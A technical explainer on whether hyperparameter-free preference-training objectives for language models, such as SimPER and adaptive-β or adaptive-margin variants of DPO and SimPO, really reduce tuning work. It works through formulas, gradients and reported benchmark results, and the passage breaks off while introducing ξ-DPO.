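# Do Tuning-Free Training Objectives Reduce the Tuning Burden?

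## What is there to tune when a model is trained on preferences?

Preference training is a late stage in making a chat model. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. Its developers then usually give it supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on examples of the responses they want. Preference training comes next and uses comparisons in which people, or another model standing in for them, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response make up a preference pair.

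In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model to score responses, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that a single formula could replace both steps. Other researchers have since published many variants of that formula, a few of which have no adjustable numbers. Their designers argue that fewer numbers to set should mean fewer trial runs, but that depends on what else a developer has to set.

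### Settings outside the formula

All of these methods train by gradient descent. A formula called the training objective, or loss, measures how badly the model does on a batch of preference pairs. The training software calculates which way to shift each of the model's weights to reduce the loss, shifts them all slightly, and repeats with the next batch. The learning rate sets the size of the shift, the batch size is the number of pairs used for each update, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth (1e-6) and batches of 64 pairs, and raised the rate from zero to its full value over the first 150 updates.

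A hyperparameter is a number that people choose before a training run, unlike the weights, which the run adjusts. Objective hyperparameters are the ones that appear in the formula for the training objective. The rest, such as learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, are training hyperparameters, and a developer still has to choose them after removing every objective hyperparameter.

### The DPO loss

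Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is the standard objective for training directly on preference pairs. For one pair, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)$$

where each response $y$ has the score

$$s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

and training minimises the average loss over the dataset. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (w and l for winner and loser). The term $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same quantity under the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model from which training started.

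The first score inside the brackets measures how much likelier the chosen response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. β multiplies the difference between them, and the logistic function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, representing the probability that the chosen response is preferred to the rejected one. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small.

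At the start of training the two models are identical, so the lead is zero, σ gives one half, and the loss is 0.69 for every pair whatever the value of β. Suppose the lead on one pair later reaches 10. With β = 0.1, the loss on that pair is 0.31, and widening the lead would still reduce it noticeably. With β = 0.5, the loss is already below 0.01, so there is little left to reduce. A larger β therefore lets training settle while the model is still close to its starting point.

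That is the job β inherited from reinforcement learning. The older method maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. The penalty stops the model from wandering into text that the reward model cannot score reliably, and from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution to this problem, in which the best model gives each response a probability proportional to

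$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward. Solving for $r$ gives β times the log-ratio of the two models, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison of two responses to the same prompt cancels that term, and the DPO loss is what remains. On this reading a high β means a short leash. The reading is incomplete, because β also scales the size of each update and so overlaps with the learning rate, as Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, showed.

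### More numbers in the formula

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, had two complaints about DPO. It needs the reference model during training, which costs memory and time. It also trains a quantity that plays no part when the model later writes text, since no reference model is present then. They looked at training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by DPO's own score, and in almost half of them the model still gave the chosen response a lower average log-probability per token than the rejected one. Their objective uses that average, $a(y)$, directly:

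$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a(y_w) - a(y_l)\,] - \gamma\big), \qquad a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

This loss has no reference model. It divides each response's log-probability by the response's length in tokens, $|y|$, because each added token lowers the total. β remains, but only as a scaling factor, and is typically 2.0 to 2.5, compared with about 0.1 in DPO. The new hyperparameter, γ, sets the margin by which the chosen response's scaled score must lead. With γ = 1.4, a lead of exactly 1.4 corresponds to a 50% preference probability, and the lead must exceed that before the loss becomes small.

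As Meng and colleagues raised γ, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the quality of its answers rose and then fell. A developer who chose γ by ranking accuracy would set it too high, so tuning it also requires generating answers and judging them.

Most comparisons include two other objectives. The first, Identity Policy Optimisation (IPO), replaces DPO's logistic function with a square, so training aims for a fixed lead instead of an ever larger one. Its loss subtracts 1/(2τ) from DPO's bracketed lead and squares the result, and τ is its only tunable number. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO was introduced because DPO can restrain the model too little and converge on one that always gives the same answer.

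*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs. The loss is $\lambda_D[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z_0))]$ on a good response and $\lambda_U[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-r))]$ on a bad one, where $r$ is the response's log-ratio against the reference model and $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence. The loss has three hyperparameters, $\beta$ and the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ on good and bad examples.

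| Objective | Numbers inside the formula | Reference model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β | yes | pairs |
| IPO | τ | yes | pairs |
| SimPO | β, γ | no | pairs |
| KTO | β, λ_D, λ_U | yes | single labelled responses |

*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar count of hyperparameters and lists zero for its own objective. Such counts somewhat overstate the tuning work. When Meng and colleagues tuned KTO as a baseline, they left both λ values at 1 and searched only over β, and Xiao and colleagues did the same. A hyperparameter with a dependable default needs no tuning unless the default fails on a particular dataset.

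### What counts as a good result

Tuning requires a score to optimize, and this literature very often uses AlpacaEval 2. In this benchmark, the tested model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, compares each pair of answers and estimates the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

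The judge is biased toward long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model's answers with its own normal answers, and its win rate was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term each for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and average the predictions to get the length-controlled (LC) win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the win rates in the same test were 41.9% and 51.6%.

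The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. That correlation covers 38 models of very different strength, so it is good evidence that the benchmark ranks strong models above weak ones. It is much weaker evidence that one-point gaps between settings of the same model, which tuning choices often depend on, reflect real differences.

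### Four parts of the tuning burden

The tuning burden is the total cost of reaching good results on a new model or dataset, counted in training runs and compute. It depends on

1. how many numbers someone has to set,
2. how wide the range of good values is for each,
3. whether good values carry over to a new model or dataset,
4. what one run costs.

Only the count of objective hyperparameters is visible in the formula. The rest takes experiments.

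The range of good values can be wider on one benchmark than on another. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO at several values of λ_D. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the model scored 52.6 at λ_D = 1, 50.6 at 0.75 and 30.5 at 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, its scores at these three values were within 1.2 points of one another.

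Carrying values over is where SimPO's margin gives trouble. Meng and colleagues tuned SimPO on two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each they used a Base version, which they had put through SFT themselves, and an Instruct version, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. These were the settings they used:

| Setting | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
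|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| β | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Learning rate, in millionths | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

γ varies more than fivefold and the learning rate more than threefold. β looks steady, but the search for SimPO tried only 2.0 and 2.5, so it could hardly have looked otherwise. In a footnote they report that a β of 10 worked better in some settings, Llama-3-Instruct among them. A wrong γ can be costly too. Setting it to zero cut the LC win rate on Mistral-Base from 21.5% to 16.8%. On Mistral-Instruct, where the tuned value was close to zero anyway, the drop was only from 32.1% to 30.9%.

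Sometimes a rule for setting a hyperparameter carries over to a new dataset even though the value does not. KTO's λ values depend on the mix of good and bad examples, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that the total weight on good examples is between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight on bad ones. They warn that a task such as preventing toxic output may call for a different balance. For a dataset with ten bad examples to every good one, the rule puts λ_D (the weight on each good example) between 10 and 15 when λ_U (the weight on each bad example) is 1, so simple arithmetic replaces most of the search.

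Hyperparameter values carry over poorly from one objective to another. The best learning rate for KTO is usually two to ten times the best one for DPO, and even β, which has a similar effect in both, may need a different value. A developer who switches objectives therefore has to search again, even if the new objective has few hyperparameters.

Dropping the reference model cut SimPO's run time by about 20% and its peak memory by about 10%, compared with an ordinary DPO implementation on the same eight GPUs. (DPO can match the memory figure if the software runs the reference model separately beforehand, which is not standard practice.) But SimPO also adds a number to search for, γ, and Meng and colleagues list its manual tuning as a limitation. A 20% saving per run allows a quarter more runs in the same time, whereas trying just two values of γ with every combination of the other settings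 doubles the number of runs. Conversely, an objective with one number fewer might work only in a narrower range of learning rates, and its user would then need the saved runs to find that range.

### Two versions of the claim

Preference-training methods were described as easy to tune before there were objectives without hyperparameters. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO matched or beat existing methods "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters". They used β = 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarisation, and noted that they had not meaningfully tuned it. A year later, Meng and colleagues called tuning crucial for every preference objective they tested, including DPO, and suspected that earlier papers had compared new methods with badly tuned old ones. The two statements are compatible, because DPO's default settings were good enough to beat reinforcement learning on the tasks of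 2023 but not necessarily good enough to beat a well-tuned rival.

The claim that an objective is tuning-free can likewise mean two things. In its weak form, it says that the formula contains no number for the user to search over. Anyone can check this by reading the formula. In its strong form, it says that the objective needs less tuning in total, or gives more robust results, than the objectives it is supposed to replace. (The phrase "tuning-free alignment" sometimes refers to steering a model through its prompt with no training at all, which is a different matter.)

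SimPER satisfies the weak claim, but Xiao and colleagues still searched over four learning rates to train with it. The strong claim also doesn't require the weak one. An objective with three hyperparameters whose defaults worked on every model would need less tuning than an objective with none that needed a new learning rate search each time.

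## How does an objective with no hyperparameters work?

SimPER meets the weak claim most clearly, because every quantity in its loss comes from the model and the preference pair. Xiao and colleagues kept SimPO's averaging over tokens and removed β, γ and the logistic function.

### Building the loss

The starting point is SimPO's average log-probability per token:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

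Undoing the logarithm gives

$$p(y) = \exp(r(y)) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the response's tokens, or its average token probability for short. Perplexity, an old measure of how well a language model predicts a text, is 1/p. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. The inverse of the perplexity is therefore p again, and SimPER's loss for one pair is the rejected response's inverse perplexity minus the chosen one's:

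$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = p(y_l) - p(y_w)$$

Here are the steps for a pair of two-token responses:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Average log-probability | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| Perplexity | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The loss is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so the loss on any pair lies between −1 and 1. With DPO and SimPO, by contrast, a pair that the model ranks very badly can produce an arbitrarily large loss.

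### What the gradient does

Because p is the exponential of r, its gradient is ∇p = p∇r. A step of gradient descent on SimPER therefore moves the model's weights in the direction

$$p(y_w)\,\nabla r(y_w) - p(y_l)\,\nabla r(y_l)$$

The step raises the chosen response's average log-probability with a force of 0.6 in the example, and lowers the rejected one's with a force of 0.3. Each response's force is its own average token probability. The corresponding direction for SimPO is

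$$\beta d\,\big[\nabla r(y_w) - \nabla r(y_l)\big], \qquad d = \sigma\big(\gamma - \beta[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big)$$

Meng and colleagues used β = 2 and γ = 1 for Llama-3-Base. With these values, d is 0.40 for this pair and both responses get a force of 0.81. DPO's gradient has the same form, but it uses total log-probabilities and computes d from the lead over the reference model.

The factor d shrinks as the chosen response pulls ahead of the rejected one, so DPO and SimPO concentrate on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin. SimPER has no such factor, so two chosen responses with the same probability get the same upward push, even if one is already far ahead of its rejected response and the other is behind. *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes SimPER as optimising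 two separate objectives, and calls its convergence "unconstrained by preference".

SimPER instead scales each response's gradient by the response's average token probability. Once training has pushed a rejected response down to an average token probability of 0.01, the scaling factor is also 0.01, and further steps barely change the response. This does part of what β does in other objectives. The drawback is that the same scaling applies to chosen responses. If a good response has a very low probability under the model, SimPER barely raises it, even though the model has the most to learn from such a pair.

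### Are the two gradients balanced?

Xiao and colleagues instead attribute SimPER's advantage to its balancing of the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses. In terms of ∇p, the bracket in SimPO's gradient is ∇p(y_w)/p(y_w) − ∇p(y_l)/p(y_l), while SimPER's is ∇p(y_w) − ∇p(y_l). As the rejected response becomes unlikely, 1/p(y_l) grows without limit, and they conclude that the rejected response comes to dominate the update in DPO and SimPO. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a similar measure, the derivative of the loss with respect to each response's probability.

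This argument is flawed because ∇p(y_l) shrinks in proportion to p(y_l), so the quotient ∇p(y_l)/p(y_l) is just ∇r(y_l), which doesn't blow up. In terms of ∇r, SimPO has equal coefficients and SimPER has unequal ones, so the conclusion depends on whether one writes the gradient in terms of ∇p or ∇r.

A better test is to compare the pushes on the logits, the raw scores the model gives candidate tokens before turning them into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by a small amount raises its log-probability by (1 − p) times that amount, where p is the token's probability. If we assume for simplicity that all tokens in a response are equally probable, and ignore differences in length, the push on each token's logit is p(1 − p) under SimPER and βd(1 − p) under SimPO. The table gives the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one, again with β = 2 and γ = 1.

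| Average token probability (chosen, rejected) | SimPER (up, down) | SimPO (up, down) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3 | 0.24, 0.21 | 0.32, 0.57 |
| 0.6, 0.1 | 0.24, 0.09 | 0.06, 0.13 |
| 0.6, 0.01 | 0.24, 0.01 | 0.0006, 0.0015 |
| 0.1, 0.6 | 0.09, 0.24 | 1.78, 0.79 |

The top row supports Xiao and colleagues, since SimPER's two pushes are nearly equal and SimPO's are not. But with the chosen response at 0.6, SimPO's downward push can never exceed 2.5 times its upward one. SimPER becomes unbalanced in the other direction, and by the third row it pushes the chosen response 24 times as hard as the rejected one. In the last row, where the model ranks the pair wrongly, SimPO mostly raises the chosen response, whereas SimPER mostly lowers the rejected one. Xiao and colleagues also call SimPER's treatment of rejected responses "more conservative", which describes it better than "balanced".

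They worry that in practice, preference training often makes the chosen responses less likely along with the rejected ones. This happens because the two responses share many words, so a training step that makes one less likely also lowers the probability of the other. Let c be the strength of this effect, scaled so that when c = 1, equal forces on the two responses leave the chosen one's probability unchanged. The chosen response becomes more likely whenever the force on it, divided by the force on the rejected response, is greater than c. Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this condition for a family of objectives in *AlphaPO*, assuming a single pair of responses and very small training steps.

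For SimPO the ratio of forces is always 1. For SimPER it is p(y_w)/p(y_l), which is 2 in the example, so the chosen response can withstand twice as much drag as under SimPO. If the two probabilities were swapped, it could withstand only half as much. SimPER therefore protects chosen responses more than SimPO does when the model already prefers them, and less when it doesn't. In training runs on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, Xiao and colleagues found that the likelihood of chosen responses fell less under SimPER than under SimPO at any of several settings, and that the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew more. On those data, the added protection seems to outweigh the lost protection, though the likelihood of chosen responses still falls.

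The missing factor d may make training less stable. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes SimPER's training stability as "relatively limited" in practice. This is weak evidence because the paper proposes a rival method, but an objective that does not shrink its updates on well-ranked pairs would plausibly depend more on the learning rate and on when training stops.

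### The total-variation theorem

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect good results. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the log-probability of the example responses, which is equivalent to minimising a KL divergence between the data and the model. That divergence becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to some response in the data, so the model has to spread its probability over all of them, including the odd ones. Total variation distance, by contrast, is half the sum, over all possible responses, of the absolute difference between the two distributions' probabilities. It ranges from 0 to 1 and increases only slightly if the model neglects a rare response.

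Their theorem states that minimising SimPER approximately minimises the total variation distance between the model and the distribution of chosen responses. If so, SimPER should make the model concentrate on the most typical good answers. The proof covers a loss without length normalisation, and it works by an upper bound. It also contains a slip. One line drops a constant of 1, after which the proof places a distance, which cannot be negative, below a negative number. Putting the constant back repairs the bound:

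$$\text{TV}(\pi_{\text{chosen}}, \pi_\theta) \le 1 + \mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss without length normalisation. Training that lowers the loss therefore lowers a ceiling on the distance.

Lowering the ceiling need not lower the total variation distance itself. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and the data contain A 60% of the time and B 40%. A model that copies these proportions is at distance 0 from the data, and its ceiling, leaving out the rejected term, is 0.48. A model that always answers A is at distance 0.4, and its ceiling is 0.40. Training on the loss favours the second model, even though it is farther from the data by the theorem's own measure. SimPER's chosen term does encourage the model to concentrate on typical answers, but this follows directly from the loss, not from any closeness to total variation. The ceiling also holds with the rejected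 term deleted, so it cannot explain what the model gains from rejected responses.

Length normalisation is a bigger gap, because the theorem covers only the loss without it, and that loss could hardly train a chat model. A 300-token response with an average token probability of 0.6 has a total probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷. Without normalisation, the loss on such a response is practically zero whatever the model does. The bound on total variation distance, 1 + 𝓛, then stays at practically 1, which no such distance can exceed anyway. With normalisation, the loss responds to training, but the bound no longer holds, because 1 + 𝓛 can be 0.4 while the true distance is close to 1.

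### The constants in the formula

A formula without hyperparameters still contains choices. SimPER's designers made at least these four:

- each average token probability enters with an exponent of 1,
- the chosen and rejected terms have equal weight,
- each response's log-probability is an average over its tokens,
- there is no reference model.

Any of them could be a setting. The exponent is the easiest to bring back. Replace each term exp(r) with exp(βr)/β, and the loss becomes

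$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \frac{p(y_l)^\beta - p(y_w)^\beta}{\beta}$$

SimPER is the case β = 1. The force on each response is now $p^\beta$, so β sets how quickly the force fades as a response becomes less likely. For the example pair, the forces are 0.77 and 0.55 at β = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 at β = 1, and 0.36 and 0.09 at β = 2. As β approaches 0, both forces approach 1 and the loss becomes a plain difference of average log-probabilities, so the force on the rejected response no longer fades as that response becomes less likely. At β = 10, the forces are 0.006 and 0.000006, and the model learns almost only from responses that are already very likely under it. The derivation from perplexity gives no reason to choose β = 1, except that it gives the simplest formula.

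Whether 1 is a good choice is an empirical matter, and two studies of related objectives suggest that the best value varies. Gupta and colleagues' objective, AlphaPO, keeps SimPO's logistic function and margin but replaces the logarithm with a curve whose shape depends on a number α:

$$r_\alpha(y) = \beta\,\frac{1 - p(y)^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

AlphaPO's score becomes SimPO's as α approaches 0. At α = −1 it is β(p − 1), which is SimPER's inverse perplexity apart from a constant and a scaling factor. The best values of α in Gupta and colleagues' experiments were 0.25 on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B and 0.1 on Gemma-2-9B. A positive α gives unlikely responses slightly more force than likely ones, the opposite of what SimPER does. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 also fell more steeply when α was negative, as it is for SimPER. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaPO had an LC win rate of 45.4%, against 42.1% for SimPO, though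 Gupta and colleagues had also retuned the margin.

This finding may not apply to SimPER, which has no logistic function around the difference. The logistic function already has a damping effect of its own, so a curve that works badly inside one may work well without it. The finding does show that the shape of the score affects results enough for some researchers to treat it as a hyperparameter.

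The other study concerns SFT, where there are only good examples and no rejected term. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared the usual loss, −log p for each token, with alternatives that included −p and −p¹⁰. The loss −p is the token-by-token counterpart of SimPER's chosen term, and −p¹⁰ corresponds to an exponent of 10. They tested eight models on 27 benchmarks. The alternatives consistently beat −log p where a model was already strong but lost to it where the model was weak, and no single objective came out ahead in between. The alternatives largely ignore unlikely tokens, which makes more sense if the model's predictions are already good than if it still has to learn the material. If the same pattern holds for preference pairs, which they didn't test, then SimPER's fixed exponent of 1 suits some starting models better than others, and its formula has no number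 that a user could adjust to correct for this.

Weighting the two terms equally looks safer, because each pair has one good and one bad response and so avoids the imbalance that KTO's weights correct. But a user who saw chosen responses becoming less likely might want to reduce the weight on the rejected term, and that weight would be another new hyperparameter.

### Removing length normalisation or adding a reference model

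Xiao and colleagues tested the remaining two choices by ablation, which means changing one part of a method and retraining. They used Mistral-7B-Base and Llama-3-8B-Base and ran ten benchmarks on each version. The table shows three of these and the mean of all ten. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, GSM8K consists of school math problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

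| Model and version | IFEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SimPER | 15.8 | 31.9 | 53.6 | 39.0 |
| Mistral, no length normalisation | 1.7 | 28.7 | 40.6 | 35.3 |
| Mistral, with reference model | 16.3 | 26.9 | 43.6 | 37.0 |
| Llama-3, SimPER | 41.8 | 51.0 | 62.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3, no length normalisation | 36.3 | 44.3 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Llama-3, with reference model | 36.7 | 45.2 | 50.8 | 43.1 |

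Both changes hurt on average, most of all on TruthfulQA. They helped on a few benchmarks, mostly by less than a point. (The same paper's main results give the unmodified Mistral model 33.0 on GSM8K instead of 31.9, so gaps of about a point mean little.)

Removing length normalisation does damage, as expected from the formula. Without it, the gradient from each response is scaled by the response's total probability, which is vanishingly small for anything longer than a few dozen tokens, so almost all of the gradient comes from the shortest responses in each batch. This formula therefore practically needs length normalisation. DPO can do without it because its logarithm keeps the gradient at a usable size however improbable the whole response is.

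Gupta and colleagues worked out that, in their family of objectives, adding a reference model amounts to giving each response its own weight. For an exponent of 1, that weight is one divided by the response's average token probability under the reference model. If Xiao and colleagues added the reference model in the same way, every response starts training with a force of exactly 1, no matter how likely it is under the model. The brake on unlikely responses then works only relative to the starting point, and the lower scores would be evidence that the original brake helps.

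These results support both choices for two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and one preference dataset, UltraFeedback. Xiao and colleagues kept the exponent and the equal weights fixed throughout, so the results are not evidence for or against either.

In their appendix, Xiao and colleagues write that SimPER needs no additional hyperparameters "beyond the learning rate", a narrower claim than the abstract's "without any hyperparameters". Even the narrower claim omits a few settings outside the formula, which they took from SimPO: batches of 128 pairs, a single epoch, a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, and a learning rate that rises over the first 10% of training and then declines along a cosine curve. They did not need to search for these values because Meng and colleagues had already found a recipe that worked on the same models and data.

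## What is left to set when a method adjusts its own hyperparameters?

SimPER removes β and γ from its objective. Other methods keep one of these hyperparameters and add a rule that sets it, either from the data before training or from the model's behaviour during training. The user must still supply the rule's inputs, such as a starting value, a target or a second model. This saves work only if those inputs carry over to new models and datasets better than the original hyperparameter did.

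Three of these methods, β-DPO, ε-DPO and LSC-DPO, adjust β in the DPO loss. Another three, RMiPO, IRPO and ξ-DPO, set the margin that SimPO calls γ.

### Rules that adjust β

A β that suits one dataset can be a bad choice for another. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, trained small Pythia models on two versions of Anthropic-HH, a set of about 170,000 dialogues in which people marked the better of two replies. In the original "low-gap" version, the two replies are often similar in quality. The "high-gap" version replaces each rejected reply with one from a small SFT model. On the low-gap data, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from about 42% to 33%. On the high-gap data, the same change raised it from 7% to 31%, according to Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *ξ-DPO*.

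β-DPO therefore raises β for batches with a large gap and lowers it for batches with a small one. Let Δ be the lead of the chosen response over the rejected one, as in the brackets of the DPO loss, and let β₀ be the starting value of β. The gap of a pair is M = β₀Δ, and the rule for each batch is

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

where $\bar M$ is the batch's average gap, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and α sets how strongly β reacts. With β₀ = 0.1 and α = 0.6, a batch whose average gap is 0.5 above the running average gets a β of 0.13. β-DPO also filters the data. It scores each pair on a bell curve centred on $M_0$ and treats pairs far out in the tails as outliers, since a very large gap teaches the model little and a very negative one may be a labelling error.

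Wu and colleagues considered a separate β for every pair but warned that it can make training unstable. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, do it anyway, in small steps. For each pair, their method, ε-DPO, chooses between the current β and two neighbours, β/(1+ε) and β/(1−ε). Ideally one would train a model at each of the three values and compare them. ε-DPO approximates the two missing models from the logits $f$ of the current model and the reference model:

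$$(1+\varepsilon)f_\theta - \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-\varepsilon)f_\theta + \varepsilon f_{\text{ref}}$$

One version of the model slightly exaggerates the changes training has made so far, as a lower β would, and another slightly undoes them, as a higher β would. If the exaggerated version separates the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly than the current model does, and the toned-down version does so less clearly, the pair gets the lower β. If the order is reversed, the pair gets the higher β. Otherwise, β stays the same. The next batch starts from the average β of the current batch.

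DPO already computes both sets of logits, so the test needs no extra pass through either model. Lee and colleagues also point out that β-DPO's results depend heavily on the micro-batch size, the number of pairs the hardware processes at once. A user who moves to GPUs with less memory might therefore get different values of β from the same settings.

LSC-DPO, from Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, works more like a thermostat. Qu and colleagues call the shrinking factor in DPO's gradient, σ(−βΔ), the learning signal and try to hold it near a target. After each batch k, with average lead Δ_k, they update β by

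$$\beta_{k+1} = \beta_k \exp\big[-\eta\,(\beta_k\Delta_k - z^*)\big]$$

Here z* is the target for the scaled lead βΔ, and η sets how fast β reacts. A target of 0.4 corresponds to a learning signal of 0.40. With that target and η = 0.1, a scaled lead of 0.6 lowers β by 2%, and one of 0.2 raises it by 2%. β settles at z*/Δ, so it falls as the model's lead on the training pairs grows. The rule starts only once the signal has dropped to a threshold, τ_start. Qu and colleagues proved that the rule is locally stable as long as ηz* is below 2. When they tested η = 8 with a target of 0.4, which breaks this condition, the signal did not follow the target.

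β-DPO and LSC-DPO can move β in opposite directions for the same batch. For Wu and colleagues, an unusually large lead marks easy or noisy data and calls for caution, so β goes up. For Qu and colleagues, it means that the loss has gone flat and that the model is learning too little, so β goes down. β-DPO compares a batch with other recent batches, and LSC-DPO compares it with a fixed target, which leaves room for both to help. But the choice of rule is itself a design decision that the user takes on trust.

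### Rules that set the margin

RMiPO, the method that *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* introduces, keeps SimPO's loss but gives every pair its own γ. The rule uses pointwise mutual information, which is log π(y|x) − log π(y), or how much likelier the prompt makes the response. A stock phrase that fits any conversation is likely with or without the prompt, so it scores low. If g is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the margin is

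$$\gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\,\exp\big(-\max(0, g)\big)$$

The bounds on the margin γ are 0.3 and 1.6. γ is 1.6 when g is zero or negative, and falls to 0.78 at g = 1 and 0.36 at g = 3, so pairs the model already separates well have to meet a smaller margin.

After training, most values of γ lay around 0.4 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 1.4 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, close to the 0.3 and 1.4 that Meng and colleagues had found by search. This is decent evidence that the rule can find a sensible margin. However, the bounds are the ends of a range that people had already searched for SimPO, so they depend on earlier tuning.

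A test of the bounds also raises doubts about how much the adaptive part contributes. These are LC win rates:

| Bounds on γ | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 38.5 | 50.4 |
| 0.3 to 1.6 (default) | 38.1 | 49.1 |
| 0.5 to 1.4 | 37.4 | 48.3 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 36.9 | 47.5 |

Performance changes slowly as the bounds change, which makes them easier to choose. But with bounds of 1.0 and 1.2, RMiPO is nearly the same as SimPO with a fixed γ of 1.1, and it still scores far above the paper's figures for tuned SimPO, 32.1 and 44.7, even though the SimPO search included γ values of 1.0 and 1.2. Most of RMiPO's lead over SimPO therefore probably comes from something other than the adaptive margin, perhaps a difference in training or evaluation.

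In IRPO, a second model supplies the margin. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, train a discriminator d(x, y) to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. Its output estimates the probability that a response came from the "winning" side, and the margin is

$$\gamma' = \beta\left[\log\frac{d(x,y_w)}{1-d(x,y_w)} - \log\frac{d(x,y_l)}{1-d(x,y_l)}\right]$$

If the discriminator gives the chosen response 0.95 and the rejected one 0.05, the bracket is 5.9, and with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.59. Pairs that are easy to tell apart get a large margin here but a small one in RMiPO.

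Jang and colleagues also describe a length-normalised version, which divides each of the two log terms by the length of its response. With 300-token responses and β = 2.5, the margin in the example drops to 0.05, and raising β to 10 increases it only to 0.20. SimPO's tuned margins run from 0.3 to 1.6, so unless the discriminator is extremely confident, this version is close to SimPO with no margin. That may be why its LC win rate on Mistral-7B-Base was only 17.8%, near the 16.8% that Meng and colleagues measured for SimPO with γ = 0.

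IRPO removes the search over γ, but Jang and colleagues still tried three values of β. IRPO also trains a discriminator, which was as large as the main model in their Mistral runs and had 1 billion parameters in their Llama runs. They used the main model's learning rate for the discriminator without a separate search, arguing that a user can easily check the discriminator's accuracy on held-out pairs. On the same GPUs, one IRPO run took 3.7 hours and one SimPO run took 1.5 hours.

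ξ-DPO needs no second model and no adjustment during training. Fan and colleagues replace SimPO's score difference with a ratio:

$$q = \frac{r(y_w) - r(y_l)}{|r(y_w) + r(y_l)|}$$

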